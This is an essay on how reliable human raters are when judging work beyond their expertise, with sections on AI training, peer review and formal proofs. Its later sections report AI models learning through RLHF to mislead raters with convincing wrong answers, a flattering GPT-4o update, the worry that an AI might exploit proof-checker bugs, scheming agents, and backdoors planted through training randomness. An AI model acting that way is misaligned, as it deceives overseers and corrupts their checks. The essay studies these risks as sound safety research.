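# How Reliable Human Evaluators Are When the Work Exceeds Their Own Expertise

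## What it means to judge work beyond one's own expertise

A rater is a person who judges the quality or correctness of a piece of work. Raters include journal referees, auditors, examiners, members of expert panels and the contractors whom AI companies pay to compare chatbot answers. Many regularly judge work they could not have produced. A referee may know the biology in a paper but not the statistics. An auditor may have to approve a valuation that a specialist built with a model the auditor has never run. How reliable such judgments are is an old question in peer review and accounting, and AI companies now face it with thousands of raters at a time.

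In December 2024 TechCrunch reported, from internal guidance it had seen, that contractors who rate the answers of Google's Gemini models could no longer skip prompts outside their knowledge. The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi. Under the old rule, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, anyone without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" was supposed to skip the task. The new rule read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked background in the field. According to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, they could skip a task only if the prompt or answer was missing altogether or if it contained harmful content that requires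 special consent forms. A contractor with no scientific training could therefore no longer decline a niche question about cardiology. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

Google spokesperson Shira McNamara replied in a statement to TechCrunch that raters also give feedback on style, format and other factors (Android Authority, *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output*, 2024). McNamara added that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help Google measure how well its systems work. Google also told Engadget that the new wording would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, since raters score only the parts they understand.

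A lay reader can tell whether an answer about heart rhythm is readable, or whether it ignores half of the question. But raters have to use the same limited knowledge to decide which parts they understand, so they may miss a wrong dose of a heart drug in a sentence that is easy to read. The issue came up again in 2025, when a rater told the Guardian about having to work faster while handling answers on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google again responded, as quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that raters supply outside feedback and do not directly affect its algorithms or models.

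### Where human verdicts enter AI development

Google describes these ratings as measurement, but elsewhere human judgments change models directly, chiefly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. People first rate or compare a model's outputs. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Finally, the developer trains the original model further to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In this last step the reward model scores outputs in place of the raters, including outputs that no person reads, and a mistake that the raters share can pass into the finished system.

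The journalist Joseph Cox used leaked documents to describe the first step at OpenAI in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026). In Project Lily, hundreds of contractors read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they believe the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of candidate replies. Some of OpenAI's projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026).

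People also grade some benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmark designers often keep to tasks that are easy to grade, so many benchmarks don't need human judgement. Benchmarks of ordinary professional work do need people to read the results. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from a range of occupations, experts from the relevant occupation ranked pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Both organisations spent money or staff time to have the work judged by people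 in the same field.

Safety review is the third place where evaluators may face work beyond their expertise. Under the Project Lily guide, contractors must escalate any task with a potential safety concern. Escalation means passing a case to a more expert or better resourced rater under a stated rule. The Gemini raters' old right to skip tasks was a crude version of it. Google's most consequential tests estimate how close a model is to a level of capability that could enable severe harm. In a document on the OECD's transparency site, Google has said it may bring in outside evaluators for these tests when it needs their expertise.

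### Three ways work can exceed a rater

"Beyond one's expertise" covers several conditions, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The simplest case is missing knowledge, where the rater lacks a fact or concept needed to check the work. The contractor with the cardiology question is an example, and the problem seems to be common. In Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, 87 per cent said that they regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training. The union represents such workers and has a stake in the answer, and the figure measures how many feel unprepared rather than how often they judge wrongly. Still, it suggests that many raters were already working beyond their training before the Gemini rule made this official. A good reference work or a different rater can supply the missing knowledge.

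A rater can also have all the relevant knowledge but lack the skill to check the work. Someone may know exactly what a security hole in a program is and still fail to find one in unfamiliar code. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and others in which people evaluated a model's summaries of passages. Even with unlimited time, the evaluators missed over half of the critical errors. They could compare each summary with its passage, so a lack of background knowledge was probably not the main obstacle.

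In other cases, the rater could carry out each step of the check, but not all of them in the time allowed. The blog post *AI Has a Secret* (2025) reports that one of the Google raters in the Guardian's investigation at first had 30 minutes per task, and later 15, for answers of about 500 words. The experts for *GDPval*, by contrast, spent more than an hour on each comparison. In the union's survey, over half of the workers whose employers give them an estimated time per task felt that the estimate is often too short for accurate work.

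These conditions overlap, because a rater with enough time can look up a missing fact and may even learn a missing skill. Casper and colleagues still treat the difference as important. They class mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could deal with them. They class poor judgement as fundamental when the task is hard to evaluate even with full information and extended time, meaning that developers would need a method other than RLHF to overcome it. If they are right, paying Gemini's raters for an extra hour would help with the long answers but not with many of the hard ones.

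Bad verdicts can also have two causes that look like a lack of expertise but are unrelated to it. First, raters may not be able to see what matters. In a robotics experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, raters watched flat renderings of a robotic hand and could not tell whether it was reaching for an object or only moving in front of it. A robotics professor would have done no better with the same images. Second, raters may not be trying. One contractor told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer.

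### How to describe a rater's errors

To score raters, an organiser needs a reference answer, the verdict that counts as correct. Suppose a group of cardiologists reviews 100 chatbot answers about heart disease and finds a serious error in 20 of them. A rater who is not a cardiologist then reads the same answers, marks 12 of the 20 flawed ones as flawed, and passes 72 of the 80 sound ones. The rater's sensitivity, the share of flawed work marked as flawed, is 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. The rater's specificity, the share of sound work passed as sound, is 72 out of 80, or 90 per cent.

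The two are worth keeping apart because overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether anyone is catching errors when errors are rare. This rater is right on 84 answers out of 100, but a rater who passed everything unread would be right on 80 while catching none of the errors, a sensitivity of zero.

Reliability is how consistently raters reach the same verdict on the same work. Validity is how closely their verdicts track the quality they are meant to measure. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. A thermometer whose readings vary at random cannot be accurate in any useful sense either.

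This reflects a distinction between random error, which differs from rater to rater, and systematic error, which raters share. If each rater's score for an essay strays from the right mark by about 6 points, in no particular direction and independently of the others, the average of nine raters strays by only about 2, because averaging divides the error by the square root of the number of raters. If all nine are instead 6 points too generous to essays with long words, their average is too, and ninety more raters with the same weakness would not change that. Google's remark that its ratings are helpful "in aggregate" is therefore sound for random error, but it does not address the contractor's worry that people without the relevant knowledge might all miss the same thing.

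Raters can also report how sure they are of their verdicts. Calibration is how closely this stated confidence matches how often they are right. A rater who claims to be 80 per cent sure of each of 50 verdicts is well calibrated if 40 are right, but overconfident if only 27 are. The note that Gemini's raters must attach to unfamiliar prompts is a very coarse confidence report, and it is useful only to the extent that raters recognise when a prompt is beyond their knowledge.

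Before the work starts, organisers often train raters on shared examples so that they apply a scale in the same way, which is called norming. Exam markers, for instance, might all mark the same ten scripts, compare results and argue about the borderline ones until they agree where a pass begins. According to Google Design, raters at Google who prepare data for a machine-learning product learn a set of guidelines and reconcile their grading differences before the launch. Norming reliably makes raters more consistent with each other, but whether it makes them more correct depends on the examples, because every rater learns any mistakes they contain.

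### Agreement, and why it can mislead

Reference answers for difficult work are expensive and sometimes do not exist, so organisers often fall back on asking whether raters agree with each other. Raw agreement overstates the case, since two people who tick boxes at random will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict, then

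κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A kappa of 0 means raters agree as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree. A negative value means they agree less often than expected by chance.

If two referees each recommend acceptance for 80 per cent of papers, by chance alone they would both accept 64 per cent and both reject 4 per cent, so their chance agreement, C, is 0.68. If they actually agree on 76 per cent of papers, kappa is 0.08 divided by 0.32, or 0.25. The experts in *GDPval* agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that each of the two pieces of work was equally likely to win, C is 0.5 and kappa is 0.42. The experts' kappa is therefore higher than the referees', even though they agreed less often.

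The usual measure for numerical scores is an intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the pieces of work rather than from differences between raters or noise. It is high when a strong grant proposal gets 9, 9 and 8 from three raters and a weak one gets 3, 2 and 3, and close to zero when each proposal gets some nines and some threes. For ordered grades, a variant of kappa called quadratic-weighted kappa penalises a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two grades are. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that it is in effect an estimate of the intraclass correlation.

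These figures are weak evidence of accuracy because none of them involves a reference answer. For example, two raters who know no pharmacology might judge 100 answers about drug interactions, half of them sound and half flawed. Fifty answers are fluent and confident and fifty are clumsy, but style is unrelated to content, so each group contains 25 flawed answers. Both raters go by style. The first passes every fluent answer and fails every clumsy one. The second does the same except on ten answers, failing five fluent ones and passing five clumsy ones, and happens to be right on half of those ten. The raters agree on 90 of the 100 answers. Chance agreement is 50 per cent, so kappa is 0.8, which most organisers would be pleased to report. Yet each rater is right on exactly half the answers, the same accuracy expected from tossing a coin.

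Organisers can set up an evaluation to expose some of the biases that raters share. Raters who tend to favour whichever answer they see first will contradict themselves when an organiser swaps the order, a check that Stanford AIMS Lab recommends for AI models that act as judges. No equally simple check exists for raters who all lack the same knowledge of pharmacology. To expose that gap, someone has to know the right answer or find a way to work it out.

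### Three views of what the verdicts are worth

People who rely on such verdicts, or study them, disagree about how useful they can be. Some think that checking is easier than doing, so people can recognise good work well beyond the level at which they could produce it. Others think that raters who cannot check the work reward what looks right, favouring fluency and confidence over correctness, much as the two raters above did. A third group thinks that fallible raters are usable as long as somebody measures their errors, because an organiser who knows how often and in which direction raters go wrong can correct for it.

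## The view that checking is easier than doing

The case for trusting raters to judge work beyond their own ability usually starts with puzzles whose answers are hard to find but quick to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but a computer can confirm a correct answer in a split second by multiplying them. The checker doesn't need to know how the solver found them.

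In computer science, a yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For example, a filled-in grid is evidence that a very large sudoku has a solution. Problems that a computer can also solve quickly from scratch form the class P. Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP, meaning that some problems can be checked quickly but not solved quickly, but nobody has proved this.

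If P ≠ NP, some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The analogy gives a rater little more than that. John Wentworth, who writes about how to make AI systems do what people intend, notes in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. It therefore can't show that checking is easy anywhere else, and nothing guarantees that advice on chemotherapy comes with evidence a lay reader can follow. Membership in NP also guarantees a short proof only when the answer is "yes". One dangerous drug interaction proves that a treatment plan is flawed, but there may be no comparably short proof that the plan contains none, which a rater claims by approving it.

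Theorists have found a similar gap outside NP. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formalize the belief that discovering true facts about a computer program is harder than checking facts someone else proposes. They also prove a version of Rice's theorem, which rules out a perfect general procedure for such questions, so checking can still be very hard.

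### Leike's argument from everyday life

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. OpenAI hoped to hand much of its alignment research to AI systems and have people judge the results, which works only if judging research takes much less effort than doing it. Football spectators who could never play professionally know which side is winning, and buyers compare smartphones that they could not build. Employers spend far less effort assessing employees than the employees spend working. If those assessments carried no information, Leike argues, promotions and firings would be essentially random, and companies that didn't assess their employees should be outcompeting the rest.

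Evaluation is easy in some of these examples because the evaluator can see the outcome. The spectators have a scoreboard, and the phone's owner finds out within a week how long the battery lasts. Leike concedes that poor products fill markets where buyers have no such check, such as the market for nutritional supplements, whose contents only a laboratory can measure.

Academic research is closer to what the raters in AI development face. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, once had separate committees review the same papers. Leike estimates that writing such a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet the committees agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject. If each committee accepts a quarter of papers, they would agree on 62.5 per cent by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.39. Agreement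 was therefore well above chance, for about one hundredth of the effort of writing the papers. However, agreement does not show that the decisions were right, and Leike limits the claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

Leike also lists exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but recognising that some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very difficult. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says the important question is whether the principle fails for the work people care about, and claims that it holds for academic research, including alignment research.

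The written version contains a more serious caveat about work designed to deceive. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training an AI model can plant a backdoor in it, and an evaluator who has never heard of the trick will miss it. Leike is also unsure how much easier it is to evaluate work than to produce it when the evaluator can't test it. Running a program that might be malicious is unsafe, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

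Leike adds that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else to use the solution. This would be a problem for human researchers too, which is a reason to hope that judging is easier but not evidence that it is.

### Splitting a hard judgement into parts

Two proposals from 2018 try to extend what a person can judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggest having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Suppose the question is whether a cancer treatment plan is sound. One system objects that the dose is too high for a patient with weak kidneys, the other disputes this, and the argument narrows until they disagree only about one line of a dosing table. The judge can read that line even if they can't assess the whole plan.

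Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in the same year. Developers first train AI helpers on tasks simple enough for people to judge. People then use the helpers to judge a harder task, and developers use those judgments to train a system that can help with an even harder one. If evaluation is easier than generation at each step, a person with helpers should be able to judge the work of a system about as capable as the helpers.

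Both proposals depend on narrowing a dispute to something checkable, which doesn't always happen. For example, an AI system can claim that a large number is prime, and an opponent in a debate may have to find a divisor to refute it, which can be far harder than making the claim. Leike answers that people could learn how statistical tests for primes work and accept the result of one as evidence. If a system has only a reliable hunch that it can't back up, the evaluator should reject its work. This protects the evaluator but discards some correct answers.

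Testing whether any such method works requires reference answers. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) introduced a research design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the people who supervise it but less capable than experts. For example, lay people could use the method being tested to supervise a model that knows more medicine than they do. Doctors would give them no help and would only grade the results at the end. Researchers can also create the gap between supervisors and model by withholding information, for instance by showing the supervisors only a paper's abstract while the model reads the whole paper. People who have read the full text then supply the reference answers.

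Sandwiching imitates the worrying situation in which nobody can grade the model, while still giving researchers access to the grades. The first such experiment appeared in 2022, and researchers later reanalyzed its results. The design is limited because somebody has to extrapolate from questions that experts can grade to questions that they cannot. Doctors also largely agree on what good medical advice is, so success on medical questions may not carry over to tasks on which competent experts may disagree.

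### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematics is the best case for this view, even though mathematicians have trouble checking each other's longest proofs. In August 1998 Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a pyramid of cannonballs, at about 74 per cent. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with huge computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, while most journals use one to three. According to Cambridge University Press' *Proving the Kepler Conjecture*, the referees checked many parts carefully and found no errors, but did not have the time or energy to verify everything. *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing* reports that in 2003 the panel said it was "99% certain" that the proof was sound.

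Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the proof's referees "became exhausted and quit". The full proof was published in 2006 without their complete certification. The referees were experts who could follow the individual steps, but there were too many steps, and some were calculations that no person could redo.

In response, Hales set out to translate the proof into a language in which software checks every step. Such software, called a proof assistant, accepts a theorem only if a small core program, the kernel, can derive it by fixed rules of logic. The kernel of HOL Light, the project's main proof assistant, is a few hundred lines long, and a reader who trusts it doesn't need to trust the proof's authors. The translation took about 20 work-years and ended in August 2014. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) calls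 a formal proof in HOL Light more reliable "by orders of magnitude" than one that has been through traditional peer review.

There was no such wait for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, who found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released it on 20 November 2026. It was 17 million lines long, about 34 times the length of the Kepler formalisation, and written in Lean, another proof assistant. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate set of checks, in which a second kernel checked all 1,484,729 declarations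 that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

People could therefore be sure of the proof before they understood it. By 22 November, Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

Proof-checking software also needs checking. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in 2026 in the number of bugs that people found, with help from AI models, in Lean's kernel and other checkers. It also describes a worry that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had seen no system attempt this unasked, but built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The Lean community used it on the Riemann proof.

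### The task that remains for people

A proof assistant confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. It cannot confirm that the statement says what people meant, so somebody has to read it. For the Kepler conjecture, where each ball has radius 1, the statement is short. For every packing there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

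centres of balls. The volume of the sphere is r³ times that of a ball, so dividing the number of balls by r³ gives roughly the share of the sphere that they fill. The formula limits this share to π/√18, about 0.74, plus c/r, which shrinks towards zero as the sphere grows. Many people who could not follow a page of the proof can check that this is Kepler's claim.

A formal statement can still contain small errors. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This error would be noticed because no proof of the statement could compile. A true statement that is weaker than the one intended is more dangerous because its proof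 compiles.

Buzzard found that readers of the mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 could easily assume, wrongly, that the Lean code released with a paper proved its main theorem. Of 290 papers that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not even state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper.

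The Riemann proof was safer in this respect because people had written the statement well before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding the statement to Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts vetted it. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. But a statement can itself be too difficult for the reader to understand. The AI company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

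### Work that comes without a check

Most work has no formal statement to check it against. Even when a requirement is precise, checking it can be harder than meeting it. In Wentworth's example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

One commenter on the post replied that a rater doesn't have to accept every piece of work. If a rater has to judge whether a pile of sand is more than six inches tall, and the pile is barely over, the rater can ask for a taller one. A rater can also send back a program that is too obscure to judge. Another commenter mentioned numbers that are the product of exactly two primes, which are easy to make and hard to recognise unless the maker also hands over the two primes. The difficulty of checking work therefore depends partly on what the rater may demand from its maker. A referee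 can ask an author for a missing calculation, but a contractor who has 15 minutes to rate a finished chatbot answer may have nobody to ask.

Wentworth objected that raters send back only what looks doubtful to them, while an adversary looks for work that will fool them. In Wentworth's view, reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. The commenter answered that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. Finding a security hole in a program may be very hard, but confirming a correct report of one is usually easy. AI systems could therefore search for flaws and people could confirm them, though confirming flaws doesn't show that none are left.

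The two sides disagree most sharply about flaws that stay hard to see even after someone points them out. Wentworth argued that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common, and suggested looking for examples in a contest for deliberately unreadable code. The commenter had looked at entries from a similar contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that lay people could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once shown them. Both points are fair, but researchers can use such contests to test the claim by planting flaws of known difficulty and measuring how much time and expertise people need to confirm them.

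Wentworth's other examples, like some of Leike's, come from shopping, but they support the opposite conclusion. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, Wentworth describes a portable air conditioner with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 on Amazon. Its single hose blows air from the room out of the window, so warm outside air leaks in to replace it. Buyers feel the cool air in front of the machine and don't notice the flaw. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* extends the argument to most household goods, and to work such as a biology paper whose text doesn't contain enough information to show whether its result is right. Wentworth expects splitting up the work to make the problem worse, because the same difficulty arises at every level when a person delegates to AI systems that delegate in turn.

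Testing by results avoids some of this, since a buyer with two thermometers could find out in an afternoon that the air conditioner performs badly, without knowing why. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, and suggests using this research to help automate the rest safely. But results can be hard to interpret or slow to arrive. In one of Wentworth's examples, a product works only if 100 workers each do their part correctly, and when it fails, the worker who built one connector can't tell whether the connector was sound. Leike discusses a hypothetical AI system that designs a drug by predicting its effects on the body but cannot explain how the drug works. Trials on people would reveal many of the drug's dangers, but not side effects that appear only after the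 trials end.

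## The view that raters who cannot check reward what looks right

Raters who cannot check a piece of work still have to judge it, so they rely on what they can perceive, such as whether the author sounds sure. Most people respond to the same signs of competence, so on this view their mistakes are systematic and adding more raters does not help.

In the best-known demonstration, from 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, reports that the actor looked distinguished, sounded authoritative and came with an impressive fictitious biography as "Dr. Fox". On three occasions he spoke for an hour, with half an hour of discussion, to a total of 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators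 and administrators. The talk consisted of meaningless words, contradictions, false logic and references to unrelated topics. In a questionnaire afterwards, the audiences rated it clear and stimulating, and nobody realised it was nonsense.

Knight writes in *The Dr. Fox Effect* that the hypothesis was that experienced students could feel satisfied that they had learned from meaningless content if the lecture was impressive enough. A single lecture can't show whether better content would have earned better ratings, so a follow-up experiment, whose abstract Discover reprinted, varied both content and delivery for 207 students. When the delivery was dull, students gave higher ratings to lectures that covered more. When it was highly seductive, their ratings no longer reflected how much the lecture covered. But students who saw the seductive lectures did better on a test of the material, so the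 delivery was not merely a distraction.

*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) repeated the original study with the original video. Every sample of students again rated the lecture favourably, but when asked directly, the students did not believe they had learned anything. The original questionnaire gave raters no way to report this. Asking raters only whether a talk was good can therefore make them look more gullible than they are.

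Armstrong tested whether academics respond to written work in a similar way. He rewrote the conclusions of four management papers in plainer language, and two of them in more difficult language as well, without changing the content. Then 32 faculty members, most of whom had refereed for journals, rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7. The plain versions scored lower overall. One passage, for example, scored 3.2 in the plain version, 3.9 in the original and 3.6 in the difficult one. Both difficult versions scored slightly below the originals, so these academics seem to have marked down simple writing rather than rewarded difficult writing. With so few passages and raters, this is only modest evidence, as Armstrong acknowledged.

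### Assertive answers and factual errors

Unlike these experiments, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) asked raters to find specific errors. Language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. The researchers told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and mark whether each answer contained a factual error. They also carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves, to have a reference for comparison.

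When the models wrote in their usual style, the researchers found factual errors in 20.3 per cent of answers and the crowdworkers in 4.3 per cent. For assertive answers, the researchers' figure rose to 24.6 per cent, while the crowdworkers' fell to 2.2 per cent. For cautious answers, the researchers' figure was 12.5 per cent and the crowdworkers' was 7.1 per cent. Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they caught at most about a fifth of the flawed answers in the usual style, 9 per cent of the assertive ones and 57 per cent of the cautious ones.

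These figures are rough. The 300 answers covered five styles, so each of the researchers' percentages rests on about 60 answers at most, and the researchers concede that their own verdicts were not strictly unbiased. Still, the gap is large, and it arose on everyday subjects that the crowdworkers could look up, which suggests that they lacked time or motivation rather than background knowledge.

A separate group of crowdworkers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. Factual errors lowered these scores much less than refusals to answer did. More assertive answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68), though they may sometimes be better. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and others of human ratings collected by Anthropic, in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, another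 preference that a model can exploit.

### How training concentrates the errors that raters miss

Raters' bias toward confident prose makes their ratings less accurate. When a developer trains a model to earn high ratings, the bias also changes the model's answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Raters approve 45 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so 45 of the 65 approved answers, or 69 per cent, are correct. The developer then trains the model on these verdicts through a reward model, as in RLHF.

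During this training, the model tries many answers, and the kinds that score well become more likely. Wrong answers that raters would catch score badly and become rarer, but those they would miss score as well as right ones, so training doesn't make them rarer. If the model can work out the right answer, giving it is one way to score better. Otherwise, the model can score better only by making a wrong answer more convincing, for instance with a firmer tone, an invented statistic or fewer of the slips that raters look for.

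In the worst case, the model learns no new right answers but learns to get 40 of its 50 wrong ones approved. Approval rises from 65 to 85, while accuracy among the approved answers falls to 45 out of 85, or 53 per cent. The raters' sensitivity, the share of flawed answers they catch, drops from 60 to 20 per cent, although they are as careful as before. A measurement of their sensitivity taken before the training would therefore now be wrong.

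Suppose instead that training goes well, and the model learns to answer correctly 20 of the 30 questions on which raters had caught its errors. It now has 70 right answers. Raters still approve nine in ten of these, or 63, along with the same 20 wrong answers. Total approval is 83, almost the same as in the bad case, but 76 per cent of the approved answers are correct. A developer who looked only at approval could not tell the two outcomes apart. Even in the good case, raters miss 20 of the 30 remaining errors, compared with 20 of 50 before training, so training on approval can improve a model and still leave mostly errors that raters don't catch.

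### An experiment on persuasion, and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this view in an experiment with small language models. In one task, a model answered a question about a story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students hired online, had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the story, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Few people could read that much in three minutes. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students with Python programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

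The researchers compared verdicts on 250 questions per task before and after training. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one based on human verdicts about such arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had no large set of verdicts, so they imitated the simple tests raters tended to write by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests.

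| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

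Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, and in the first, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Raters used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they don't seem to have put in less effort. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed every test a rater wrote.

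In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the training code and found that it cut the stories off too early. In 86 to 88 per cent of the examples, the model lacked the information to identify the right answer. The reward models received no story, so they could only score how plausible an argument sounded. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and in a rerun it learned to pick the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

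Chandna and colleagues corrected the setting that used general chat preferences. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, the opposite of the original result. When they kept the newer model but withheld the full stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with human raters or rerun the other two settings. In the programming setting, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

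*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many companies without the largest computing budgets still cut texts short, and that withholding the story from a reward model simulates people who have no time to check a long article. The critics answer that the original paper mentioned neither feature and presented its set-up as standard practice.

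The critics are right that the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading models. But it did measure what happened to people's judgement once a model had trained on rewards that could not track the truth, and nobody has shown those measurements to be wrong. In the corrected run, accuracy rose when the reward model could compare an argument with the story, which fits the same explanation. The outcome depends on whether the source of the reward can check the work, and the worry is that raters can't check work beyond their expertise.

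The critics also accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model so flattering that it was unreliable.

### Fuzzy tasks in research

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply the argument to the plan Leike defended, which is to hand much of alignment research to AI systems. Each generation of AI agents would help produce an overall safety assessment of the next, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They assume that the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it, and argue that people could still end up with a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

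It distinguishes between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as mathematical proofs, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a paper's results imply, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. The paper is concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People can judge some other fuzzy tasks reliably. For example, they can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though they find it hard to define exactly what makes something a bus.

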